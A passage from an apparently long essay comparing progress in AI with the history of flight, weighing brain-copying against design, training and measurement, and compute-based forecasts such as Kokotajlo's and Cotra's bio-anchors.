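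That puts neural networks in roughly the same position as the airplane. If we count them as half a copy, the forecast for the next machine that does mental work is 3.5/5, or 70 percent, midway between the two earlier figures. On the question of whole brain emulation, they are another case in which engineers got results without a replica, as Tyler would expect. But they count strongly against Wilkes's view that animals usually mislead engineers who look to them for ideas, because the most successful technology in AI began as a simplified theory of the nerve cell.

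## Does intelligence differ from flight because it is poorly understood?

When engineers simplified the nerve cell, they had no theory of intelligence they could use to decide what to leave out. The Wright brothers were better placed because they could measure a model wing's lift in a wind tunnel. Many people think this difference undermines the comparison between AI and the airplane.

They argue, roughly, that inventors could design an airplane instead of copying a bird because lift is a measurable force whose principles experiments could reveal. Intelligence has no agreed theory, so nobody can calculate in advance whether a given design will think. An engineer who doesn't know what makes something work should stay close to an example that works, and the brain is the only proven example of general intelligence. They conclude that copying is the safer course for AI, even if it was a poor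 one for flight.

Some of the best support for this comes from Hayes and Ford, who wanted AI to stop imitating people. They still defended the early inventors who fixed a beak to the front of a flying machine, because nobody knew how birds flew and the beak might have kept the bird stable. "When one's ignorance was almost total", they wrote, it was sensible to copy as much as possible, if only to learn which features were essential. They thought computer science had since ended that kind of ignorance about thought. Someone who doubts this can accept their defense of the beak and conclude that AI is still at the stage where copying is sensible.

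In *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) said that aerodynamics had shown airplane designers that feathers and flapping were not crucial, and asked what "the equivalent of aerodynamics" is for understanding intelligence. A year later he sat on a panel where the astronomer Janna Levin asked how anyone could make an artificial mind without understanding the human one. Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) reports that the AI researchers present treated this as a trick question, and thought the field should look for the principles of intelligence instead of trying to reproduce a brain.

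The objection works only if poor understanding hurts designers more than it hurts copiers. Showing that intelligence is unlike flight would only lower *s* in the earlier formula, and even with *s* at 30 percent, designed AI kept a 62 percent chance of coming first. The objector also needs *r*, the chance that designed AI comes first if intelligence is a different kind of case, to be low. If *r* falls from 50 to 20 percent, that 62 percent chance drops to 41 percent.

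### Did the Wrights understand flight?

The mathematical theory of lift played no part in the design of the first airplane, so designers can evidently succeed without a full theory. At the 2017 NIPS conference, the researcher Ali Rahimi compared current practice in machine learning to alchemy because people relied on methods they could not explain. LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they become important in practice.

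He also described how waiting for a theory can hold back a field. Researchers had no guarantee that training a neural network would reach a good answer, although in practice it often did. By his account, the field therefore dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with better proofs.

This is in some tension with his Paris lecture, in which he credited aerodynamics with showing which features of a bird to ignore. The later statement is more accurate history. Cayley had separated lift from thrust by 1799, a century before anyone could calculate the lift of a wing, and this distinction was enough to show that a wing need not flap. Inventors managed with a partial analysis and many measurements.

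Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give a similar account of flight in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) They write that trial and error and inspiration from nature produced the airplane, which motivated the development of aerodynamics. Aerodynamics then improved aircraft and helped explain how birds fly. They hope that a theory of artificial networks will likewise help explain the brain. If so, we may understand the brain only after we have built artificial networks and developed a theory of how they work.

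A critic named Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat, rejects LeCun's parallel. He says engineering of that kind was "built atop natural science", whereas deep learning owed more to a metaphor about neurons than to a clear idea of what intelligence is. He is right about the airplane. The Wrights inherited Newton's mechanics and an equation for lift, and although one of its constants was wrong, they knew from the equation what to measure. They also had a target, since a machine that weighs 750 pounds with its pilot needs 750 pounds of lift. Someone designing a mind has no such figure. LeCun's examples show that engineers can succeed without a finished theory, but they do not show that engineers can succeed without a way to measure progress.

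### How does a copier know what to copy?

Our poor understanding of intelligence is also a problem for anyone trying to copy the brain. In his Paris lecture, LeCun asked how anyone can know which details of the brain are important and which are accidents of evolution or constraints of biochemistry. He concluded that copying without understanding the principles is "doomed to failure".

His example was Clément Ader's bat-winged flying machine. Scienceline reports that the physicist Max Tegmark used the same example on the 2017 panel, contrasting the Wrights' wind tunnels with Ader's obsession with nature. More specifically, Ader's trouble was that he copied the bat's wings, which he could see, but not its ability to balance, which was just as essential.

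Someone copying the brain has many chances to make the same mistake. In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) pointed out that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. He attributed this to how easily wiring forms in biology, where each fibre can grow separately and in three dimensions. A copier can't tell by looking at the brain's dense wiring whether it is a principle of intelligence or just what evolution does when wiring is easy to grow.

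Marr thought researchers could answer such questions only if they kept three levels of explanation apart. The highest level is what a system computes and why. The middle level is the method, meaning how the system represents information and what steps it follows, and the lowest is the physical machinery. A supermarket cash register and a child adding two numbers on paper perform the same computation, and may even follow the same steps, with entirely different machinery. Students once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a computer that played perfect tic-tac-toe.

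David Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, and wrote that "it just cannot be done". Feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. An anatomist can trace the wiring that makes cells in the retina respond to small circular patches of the scene, but to explain why the patches are circular, we need some mathematics about what the eye has to extract from an image.

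Marr's own work suggests that even a good theory of the task leaves the method open. He and Tomaso Poggio wrote two procedures for matching the views from the two eyes, which people do to judge depth. Both followed from the same theory of the task, but experiments on human vision showed that the brain does not use the first and probably uses something like the second. An engineer building a machine to judge depth would have had no reason to prefer the brain's method unless it performed better.

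Marr's remark about feathers is an argument against copying parts of a brain in the hope that they are the important ones. It is a weaker argument against copying the whole brain, because Marr was writing about how to understand a system, and a complete copy might work without anyone understanding it.

Hayes and Ford's defence of the beak suggests another way around the problem, which is to copy everything first and then find out what mattered. This is useful only once the copy works. Suppose a bird has ten features that might be essential. If a machine with all ten flies, its builder can remove one at a time and learn in ten tests which ones it needs to fly, provided that no feature can stand in for another. But if the machine doesn't fly, removing features probably won't help. There are 1,024 combinations of the ten, and possibly none of them works, because flight also requires an eleventh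 feature that the builder never noticed. People who strapped feathered wings to their arms were in this position.

A contributor to an online forum went further and attacked the reasoning behind partial copies. An alchemist who glazes a lump of lead yellow makes it look more like gold, but it is still lead. Beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but that isn't why the board can add. The contributor proposed asking inventors to explain why their machine should work, without letting them mention the natural thing it resembles. The Wrights could have answered that a moving wing pushes air downward and the air pushes back. Someone who expects a computer to become intelligent because it matches a brain's operations per second has no comparable answer.

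This is a good test of whether someone understands a machine, but it is too strict as a rule about where to get ideas. Other members of the forum replied that analogies are excellent for generating guesses, as long as someone checks them. Cayley did this when he took his figures from a rook and then calculated the pull a man-carrying machine would need. The test also applies to people who expect designed AI to succeed because designed flight did. If they can't explain their confidence without mentioning airplanes, they too are relying on a resemblance.

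### Training finds what nobody designed

The objection leaves out a third option, in which engineers neither copy a solution nor work one out themselves. When they train a neural network, they supply the network, the examples and a measure of error, and the training procedure finds the weights. LeCun compared this procedure to walking down a mountain in fog, always taking the steepest way down in the hope of reaching the village in the valley.

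The smallest network in his lecture has only two weights, and its output is

output = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × input.

Suppose we want an output of 1 when the input is 1. The error is then (1 − *w*₁*w*₂)², which is zero for any two weights whose product is 1. If both weights start at 0.5 and training takes small steps, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 2 and 0, they end at about 2.06 and 0.49. If both start at zero, they never move, because a small change to either one leaves the output at zero. The engineer decided what counts as a right answer but did not choose which pair of weights would produce it. By 2016, networks had hundreds of millions of weights, too many for anyone to choose by hand.

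The success of language models surprised even some of the people who had helped make it possible. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun says he had spent at least ten years training systems to predict video, hoping they would learn how the world works, but had not expected such a simple kind of prediction to work so well for text. Simon and colleagues write that trained networks now perform a wide array of tasks at a superhuman level, but no unified scientific framework explains how or why. They add that people found most of the training methods by trial and error.

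This is the most damaging reply to the objection. If engineers can build capable machines without knowing how those machines work, our poor understanding of intelligence is no longer a special reason to copy the brain. Engineers still need a measurable goal and a network capable of reaching it, but that is a much weaker requirement than a theory of intelligence.

Training does not remove every reason to study nature, however. George warned against expecting a learning process with no built-in assumptions to arrive at intelligence. Evolution needed millions of years and much luck, and it worked with proteins and cells that already obeyed the physics of the world animals had to survive in. He thought the brain embodies assumptions about that world that are specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to be useful for many tasks, and that AI researchers should look there for those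 assumptions. Lake and colleagues also wanted to build more structure into networks, and expected future networks to look very different from those of 2016. Both papers give a reason to look for such structure in the brain, though neither shows that it is the only place to find it.

Language models also depend on people in a more obvious way: they learn from what people have written, which is why Karpathy called them imperfect replicas. This training imitates human behaviour without copying the brain mechanisms that produced it. So engineers did, in a sense, follow the objector's advice to stay close to a working example, but they copied its output, which they could collect in enormous quantities without knowing anything about neurons. Whatever credit copying deserves here, very little of it goes to brain-inspired AI and none to whole brain emulation.

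Engineers who train a machine they don't understand may also have trouble relying on it. Marr complained in 1982 that with many AI programs, the only way to find out whether they could handle a case was to run them. LeCun describes much the same problem with language models in his conversation with Manyika. People ask an endless variety of questions, and a model that has seemed amazingly smart can answer an unfamiliar version of a simple one with nonsense. The Wrights, by contrast, could calculate before takeoff that their machine would lift its own weight.

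### What do researchers know about trained networks?

A trained network is much easier to study than a brain. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know the network's structure, its data, its goal and the rule that changes its weights, and can record every weight at every step. A theory is still hard to find because the network has so many parts, which affect one another in so many ways. Simon and colleagues call present understanding "primitive", but list several results that they think belong to an emerging theory.

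In some simplified networks, a theorist can work out exactly where training will end before it begins. In the example with two weights, very small training steps leave *w*₁² − *w*₂² unchanged. If the weights start at 2 and 0, this value is 4. The only positive weights that keep it at 4 and have a product of 1 are about 2.06 and 0.49, so training will end there. Similar conservation laws hold in much larger networks, but there they only narrow the possible end points.

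Researchers can also explain some regularities in realistic networks. Training is like descending into a valley with curvature *c* in steps of size η. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*c*. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves every time. With a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away on the other side. The distance grows whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. When experimenters train networks on all their data at once, the sharpest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and hovers there. Theorists have a good quantitative account of why it stops climbing, but for realistic networks they still can't explain why it climbs.

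One result resembles the Wrights' work with model wings. The best step size for training normally changes as a network gets wider, so a step size tuned on a small network is wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how to adjust the network so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Engineers can now tune a small network and use the same settings on a large one, which is more expensive to train. The mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

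The layout of convolutional networks is modeled on the cat's visual cortex, while transformers draw much less on the brain. Yet according to Simon and colleagues, the two perform similarly on images when they have the same computing power, data and training methods. In another experiment, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. If such different designs produce such similar results, many of the brain's details may not need to be copied.

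That inference is limited because all these systems are neural networks that learn by gradually reducing an error. The experiments cannot show whether a machine without anything like neurons would reach the same result. Researchers also find that networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, but the apparent strength of this convergence depends on how they measure similarity.

Simon and colleagues propose to call the future theory "learning mechanics", and they expect it to predict how training proceeds and how well the resulting network performs. Even a complete version might not answer LeCun's question, because it would explain how a network learns to make few errors on its task without defining which tasks a system must perform, and how well, to count as intelligent. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun still regards how intelligence emerges from interacting neurons as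 an open question, and he thinks the field needs a few more conceptual breakthroughs.

### Is there anything like lift for intelligence?

Lift was useful to designers because they could state it in pounds, without mentioning birds. They could also measure it on a small model and scale up the result, and they knew how much they needed because lift has to equal weight. A measure of intelligence with the same advantages would answer much of the objection, even without a theory behind it.

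Prediction error is the closest thing in artificial intelligence to lift. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and its error is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability it gave the right word. The error is 2 bits if that probability was one in four, and 1 bit if it was one in two. Simon and colleagues call the average error on unseen examples the single most important measurement of any learning system. It falls regularly as networks get more data, computing power and parameters, so researchers can measure it on small models and extrapolate, though nobody can yet explain why it falls at the rates it does. Engineers can calculate how much lift an aircraft needs from its weight, but no theory predicts how low the error must be, in bits per word, before a machine can reason.

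Prediction error also works better for text than for video. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun explains that a language has a limited number of words, so a program can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable, and training a system to predict every pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter. He prefers to train systems to predict a simplified description of what comes next, so they must also learn what to leave out.

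Scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, are easier to interpret, but they are also easier to raise without improving the ability being tested. George's story of a researcher who sets out to build a flying machine and ends up with a catapult illustrates this danger. If we measure flight by distance travelled through the air, a catapult that throws a stone 300 metres beats the Wrights' best flight of 1903, which covered about 260 metres. The measurement is accurate, but it leaves out nearly everything people wanted from a flying machine, such as staying up, steering and landing safely.

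George was thinking of a well-known program that had learned to play the video game Breakout at what its developers called human level. His team found that it played much worse after changes people hardly notice, such as a different screen brightness. He proposed that researchers reserve the phrase "human-level" for tests in which a machine has to learn from few examples and handle new questions or tasks, as well as material unlike its training data. Adding these conditions to a test of intelligence is roughly like adding a requirement to turn and land to a test of flight.

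Another possibility is to measure how long a task a machine can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. A catapult does badly on this measure, because long tasks leave many chances to go wrong. If a machine gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any mistake is fatal, it will finish a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9 percent, it will finish a 693-step task about as often. Task length therefore favors reliable machines, and it is close to what employers want from a machine. But it is more like the duration of a flight than like lift. The Wrights' 59 seconds in the air showed that the design worked, but gave little guidance on what shape to make the next wing. The measure also depends on how long people take, so it can't be applied without them.

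Ader's Éole produced enough lift to leave the ground, but lift alone was not enough for controlled flight. According to Hayes and Ford, the Wrights succeeded because they treated power-to-weight ratio, lift and the different kinds of control as separate problems and solved them one at a time. Intelligence may also need several measures. LeCun's list would include finding a useful level of description, predicting the results of actions, and searching for a plan, but other researchers divide the subject differently.

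The objector is partly right about measurement. Engineers have a precise quantity to guide training and several rough ones to judge the results, which is enough to make steady progress. But they have nothing that connects the training quantity to the others the way the lift equation connected a wing's size to the weight it could carry.

### When the goal is to match a person

Another objection to the comparison with flight is that matching people is a major goal of AI, whereas airplanes never had to match birds. Zador and colleagues, who raise this objection, propose to pursue human-level intelligence through an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave so much like the real one that an observer can't tell them apart. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The researchers reason that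 perception and movement took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and abstract thought took very little time, so most of the work needed for human-level intelligence would be finished once a machine had an animal's basic abilities.

But human-level and human-like are different goals. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that a machine could reach human-like judgments through internal representations that are nothing like ours. A less accurate machine could be more human-like if it makes the mistakes people make. Human-level ability is a standard of performance and does not dictate the method used to reach it. A robot beaver with no neurons could pass even the embodied Turing test, which requires animal-like behaviour.

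LeCun also doubts that "human-level" is a single standard. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised, because otherwise a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. A machine may be better than people at one task and worse at another.

Zador and colleagues have a stronger case when a machine needs many abilities at once, as in their example of one that has to fly through a forest and land on a branch. The longer the list of requirements, the more an engineer can gain from studying an animal that already meets them. This supports taking ideas from the brain, but engineers still have to choose which ones. Zador and colleagues themselves say the greatest challenge will be identifying which details of the brain's circuits, physics and chemistry are important and which researchers can ignore.

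People sometimes value human-like thinking in a machine for its own sake. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) accepts that AI can succeed by methods unlike human thought, such as AlphaGo's unfamiliar strategies in the board game Go. But he thinks the analogy with flight may mislead, because flight obeys well-understood physical laws while intelligence is tied to goals, values and contexts. A patient, for example, may want a medical AI to reason in a way that doctors can follow, and Banerjee expects human-like reasoning to make such systems easier to interpret and trust. He adds that it is harder to decide whether a machine has moral status if it works in a radically different way from us.

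*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* gives two more practical reasons. People can more easily predict what an AI partner will do next if it reasons as they do, and researchers who want to simulate human behaviour need a system that behaves like a human.

These are good reasons to make some machines human-like, but they apply mostly to Marr's higher levels, the problem a system solves and the steps it takes. They give little support to copying the brain's machinery. People can't read the wiring of their own brains, and doctors understand a colleague's diagnosis by listening to the reasons for it. A program that reached its diagnosis by steps a doctor could follow would meet Banerjee's requirement on any hardware, provided it reported the steps it actually used.

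## Can greater power make up for missing understanding?

The people who built the first airplanes had no finished theory of flight, but their engines kept getting lighter and stronger, mostly thanks to engineers with no interest in flying. AI researchers have benefited similarly from growth in compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running a system. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo (2021), then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that such gains can matter more than understanding. He wanted to know when AI will become "transformative", which roughly means that it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

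Many people thought an artificial mind was a long way off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient compared with a neural network. Kokotajlo called this whole class of arguments bogus.

### Why a complicated brain proves little

Kokotajlo asked readers to suppose that transformative AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. He thought human brains would look exactly the same in that world as in ours.

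A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Evolution therefore favoured clever tricks that packed the same abilities into a small brain. Ten times as much training would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten, so it was better for some behaviour to be instinctive. The search for these tricks took almost no extra resources, because millions of individuals were already living and reproducing over millions of generations. Much of the brain's complexity may also serve purposes other than intelligence, such as making an animal want to reproduce, since a brilliant animal without that drive would leave few descendants.

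If the brain would probably be complicated whether AI is hard or easy, its complexity is weak evidence about how hard AI is. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that AI is hard, and that the chance of the brain being complicated is 99 percent if AI is hard and 95 percent if AI is easy. Finding that the brain is complicated then raises the probability that AI is hard from 50 percent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 percent.

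Some properties of the brain may still matter. Kokotajlo accepted that the argument works if someone can show that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough compute. Airplanes didn't need to flap, but they did need a method of control, which the Wrights worked out within a few years of taking up the problem. The satirical essay *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* mocks people who point to a difference without showing that it matters. It reassures birds that no plane can match a hummingbird's stability in a near-tornado, and that planes have to keep refuelling.

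Kokotajlo's own example of a good argument concerns how much data machines need to learn. Running a company or designing a chip offers few chances to practise, so a machine that learns slowly would make expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it learned them. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from as little data as people do, and somewhat larger networks may not close the gap. Kokotajlo found this argument respectable but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was far off because of energy efficiency or control. One reader replied to the claim about data by citing EfficientZero, a program from later in 2021 that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. That is impressive, but a video game is much easier to practise than running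 a company.

### Engines, muscles and the date of the first flight

The positive half of the argument is a forecast, which Kokotajlo gives to an imagined optimist of the late 1800s called Shorty. Shorty predicts that flying machines will arrive within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio, the power they deliver per kilogram. Shorty's modern counterpart predicts that AI will arrive within a few years of there being enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain for the length of a human lifetime.

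Kokotajlo began his first draft on intuition alone. Halfway through, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He hired Amogh Nanjajjar to collect figures for more engines and plot them by date. The graph shows the ratio rising over time and reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flight, in the early 1900s. The data are rough. Many engines had no usable figures, and the line for birds comes from the muscles of one species. Most of the steam engines appear too weak because the recorded weight was that of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guessed that the engine made up half of that weight, which would double its ratio.

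The Flyer's engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms. A horsepower is 746 watts, so its power-to-weight ratio was

12 × 746 / 80 ≈ 112 watts per kilogram.

Kokotajlo estimated that human muscle at its best produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. If the Flyer's engine roughly matched bird muscle, 80 kilograms of human muscle would have given the plane little more than one horsepower.

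Matching a bird's power per kilogram was about enough because the power a flying machine needs per kilogram is proportional to its speed divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. The Flyer's huge, lightly loaded wings let it fly about as slowly as a rook would if its wings carried the same load per square foot, so it needed roughly a bird's power per kilogram. A heavier machine with smaller wings would have had to fly faster and so would have needed a better engine. The milestone therefore depended partly on the Wrights' choice of design.

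Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. The Wrights' propellers are evidence for this. They were about a third more efficient than earlier ones, so with the older kind the Flyer would have needed 16 horsepower instead of 12. Better engines were already available. The engine in Samuel Langley's rival machine of 1903 produced about 52 horsepower and weighed about 94 kilograms, which works out to roughly 410 watts per kilogram.

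But Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River twice that year, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. It had ample power, with nearly four times the Flyer's power-to-weight ratio. Ader's Éole is even stronger evidence against the claim about decades, because it had enough power to leave the ground in 1890. If engines were barely good enough by then, solving the remaining problems, above all control, took up to thirteen more years. The graph is good evidence that nobody could have flown an airplane in 1850, but weaker evidence that power determined the date more precisely than that.

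Kokotajlo himself called flight weak evidence about AI. He wanted a thorough study of other attempts to design something with an obvious counterpart in nature, and thought that if flight proved typical, it would be strong evidence that AI was near. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, set out to compare evolved and engineered solutions more widely, but listed the work as in progress, with no results.

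### When does more power make a problem easier?

Kokotajlo argued that extra power makes it easier to find a design that works, because cruder designs become good enough. As an example, he sketched a U-shaped craft with a helicopter rotor on each tip and its weight slung low to keep it upright. But extra power can't make a bad design work. He said Leonardo's flying machine would still have failed with an engine a hundred times as strong.

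Readers pointed out that the craft would not keep itself upright, and he admitted the mistake. A rotor fixed to the frame tilts with it, so its thrust always acts in the same direction relative to the craft, and gravity acts at the centre of mass, however low that is. Neither force turns the craft upright again. He still stood by his general point, but his mistake was about control, which Ader had also failed to solve, and someone would have had to understand balance even with a hundred times the power.

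Another reader asked whether other technologies might support the opposite conclusion, and suggested nuclear fusion. An optimist about fusion could also name the key variables, temperature and pressure, and propose stronger magnets whenever the hot gas escapes. Physicists have known since the 1950s roughly how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long it must hold together. They have made enormous progress on all three, but fusion still doesn't power homes. Brute force worked in a way, since the hydrogen bomb of 1952 released a lot of fusion energy, but controlling the reaction has taken much longer.

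Flight and fusion differ in whether increasing the key variable makes the rest of the problem easier or harder. A stronger engine makes up for a heavy frame or a poor propeller, while a hotter gas is harder to contain. AI has so far resembled flight, because larger networks usually perform better and learn more from the same amount of data. That could change. A more capable system may also be harder to control, which would make AI more like fusion in the respect that matters most to anyone who has to rely on it.

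Another objection is that flight may be the easier problem, because it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This is a fair concern, but what is hard for evolution can be easy for engineers. Vogel's examples are wheels and metal tools, which engineers find easy although animals almost never have them. Parts of intelligence have also evolved more than once. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) mentions that crows and their relatives use tools and communicate.

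### Is human-level intelligence on the Moon?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020), in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, told the same history with a different ending. He compared AI research from 1956 onwards to flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected AI to transform war, trade and daily life as aviation had, with people still involved in its use for many decades. But he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to an airplane can do because it requires rockets, which work on different principles.

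Brooks added that nobody knows how hard AI is, and he used gravity as a comparison. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and he doubted that today's chemical rockets could put people into orbit. The speed needed for orbit would also double, which would square the ratio of a rocket's fuelled weight to its empty weight. A ratio of 10 to 1 would become 100 to 1. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have calculated whether chemical rockets would be enough, and he thought AI was in the same position.

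Brooks and Kokotajlo both compare deep learning to the engine, but Kokotajlo's optimist puts human-level intelligence at the height where birds fly. We can't tell from the history of aviation which view is right, and Brooks openly said that he held his beliefs first and looked for an analogy afterwards. If Brooks is right, systems built on the same basic design should become very useful and then level off well short of people, whereas if the optimist is right, they should keep closing the gap as compute grows.

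By 2026 the gap had narrowed considerably. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. It says that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, was moving through those that take hours, and was about to reach those that take a full day. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems.

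These systems are still neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so they are strong evidence against Brooks's forecast, at least for work done at a computer. He was right that the effects would be large. He could also point out that METR's tasks mostly involve software, and that none of this shows a robot coping with an unfamiliar kitchen. But these systems have come so far in six years that there is reason to doubt the goal is as far beyond them as the Moon is beyond airplanes.

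The optimist's milestone has also held up reasonably well, though it is hard to date. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, a brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Growing up takes about a billion seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives a much higher figure for the same period, about 10²⁷. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and compute for the largest models has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, training would have passed the lower figure in about 2022 and would pass the higher one in about 2027.

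Size fits less well. The largest networks that Olin-Ammentorp mentions have somewhat over a trillion weights, while the brain has about 500 trillion synapses. If a weight is the counterpart of a synapse, AI became very capable while it was still much smaller than a brain.

### How much of the progress was power?

An old forecast provides the best record of what compute contributed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute transformative AI would need and when somebody could afford it. She based the compute estimate on several comparisons with the brain and evolution, and her middle estimate for the date was about 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the importance of compute but calls the date far too late.

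The main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result. Cotra assumed that methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent, or a tripling. Together with the 3.6-fold growth in compute, this made training about 10.7 times as effective each year, instead of the roughly 3.6 times she had expected. A ten-billion-fold improvement takes 18 years at her rate and just under 10 at the actual rate.

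By these figures, compute did not simply replace ideas. On a logarithmic scale, which is the natural one for quantities that multiply, the 3.6-fold gain from compute makes up 54 percent of the total and the threefold gain from methods makes up 46 percent. But researchers found many of the ideas by trial and error, which itself takes compute, and few of them came from studying the brain. The Wrights' propellers were a similar contribution.

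### Does nature still lead on efficiency?

Nature's designs are often said to be far more efficient than ours, and flight is one of the few cases where somebody has done the sums. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines. It uses the distance travelled on a given amount of energy, and the same distance multiplied by the weight of the flyer. These are its middle estimates for five of them:

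| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |

The butterfly leads the last column by so much mostly because it weighs only about half a gram. *flights of wonder*, a post about the project, says that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. Once weight is included, the 747 is more efficient than the butterfly, and the albatross is only 2 to 8 times as efficient as the 747. The satirist's claim that birds use "orders of magnitude less energy" to lift the same mass is exaggerated for modern airliners but fair for the Flyer, which changed the world despite being about 50 times less efficient than an albatross.

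AI Impacts calls this weak evidence, because the examples are few and none evolved or was built purely to save energy. The answer also depends on the measure used. Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, reviewed published estimates of the best ratio of lift to drag for gliding birds and for drones under 20 kilograms. This ratio is also the number of metres a glider can travel for each metre it sinks. They expected birds to be more efficient, but found no definitive evidence that any species was more or less efficient than a comparable drone, because different methods of measuring birds give results that vary too much. The ratio also leaves out skill in using the wind, which explains part of an albatross's success at sea.

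Cotra used comparisons of this kind to estimate how far AI would fall short of the brain. Epoch AI summarises her view as that human-built things are generally not very efficient compared with nature. This was one reason she gave only 5 percent weight to the idea that a human lifetime's worth of compute would be enough. *Biological Anchors* says she assumed that AI would need ten times the brain's compute to run. *Open Thread 422*, another post on the blog, passes on criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, of a larger penalty of about 300-fold, which seems to concern learning algorithms. Cotra based this penalty on examples such as kidneys and dialysis machines, leaves and solar panels, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty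 years earlier or later.

The criticism is sound. A solar panel turns more of the sunlight it receives into usable energy than a leaf does, and a dialysis machine is much worse than a kidney, but neither fact is evidence about neural networks. It is also unclear why nature's lead should be about the same in unrelated fields. But the penalty mattered less than one might expect, because when training becomes 10.7 times as effective each year, engineers make up a 300-fold disadvantage in less than two and a half years.

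### Energy and data in brains and machines

People often compare a brain's power consumption with a computer's, but the comparison is misleading if the computer does more work. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) cites an estimate of 17 watts for the brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, more than 100,000 times as much. If the cluster serves 100,000 people at once, it uses 20 watts per person.

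Olin-Ammentorp, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, tried to correct for this by comparing energy per unit of language. People converse at 100 to 300 words a minute. At 200 words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules a word, or about 3 joules per token, the word fragment that language models process. He found that models running on an ordinary, somewhat dated processor used about as much energy per token as people, or less. However, he included any model that scored at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 system that falls well short of an expert, so the models and people weren't doing equal work.

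He also compared the smallest steps. About 500 trillion synapses, each active 0.7 times a second on 20 watts, perform

500 trillion × 0.7 / 20 ≈ 17.5 trillion operations per joule,

which he rounded to 20 trillion. Most AI chips remain below this, some of them far below, but the best are getting close, partly because they now store numbers with less precision.

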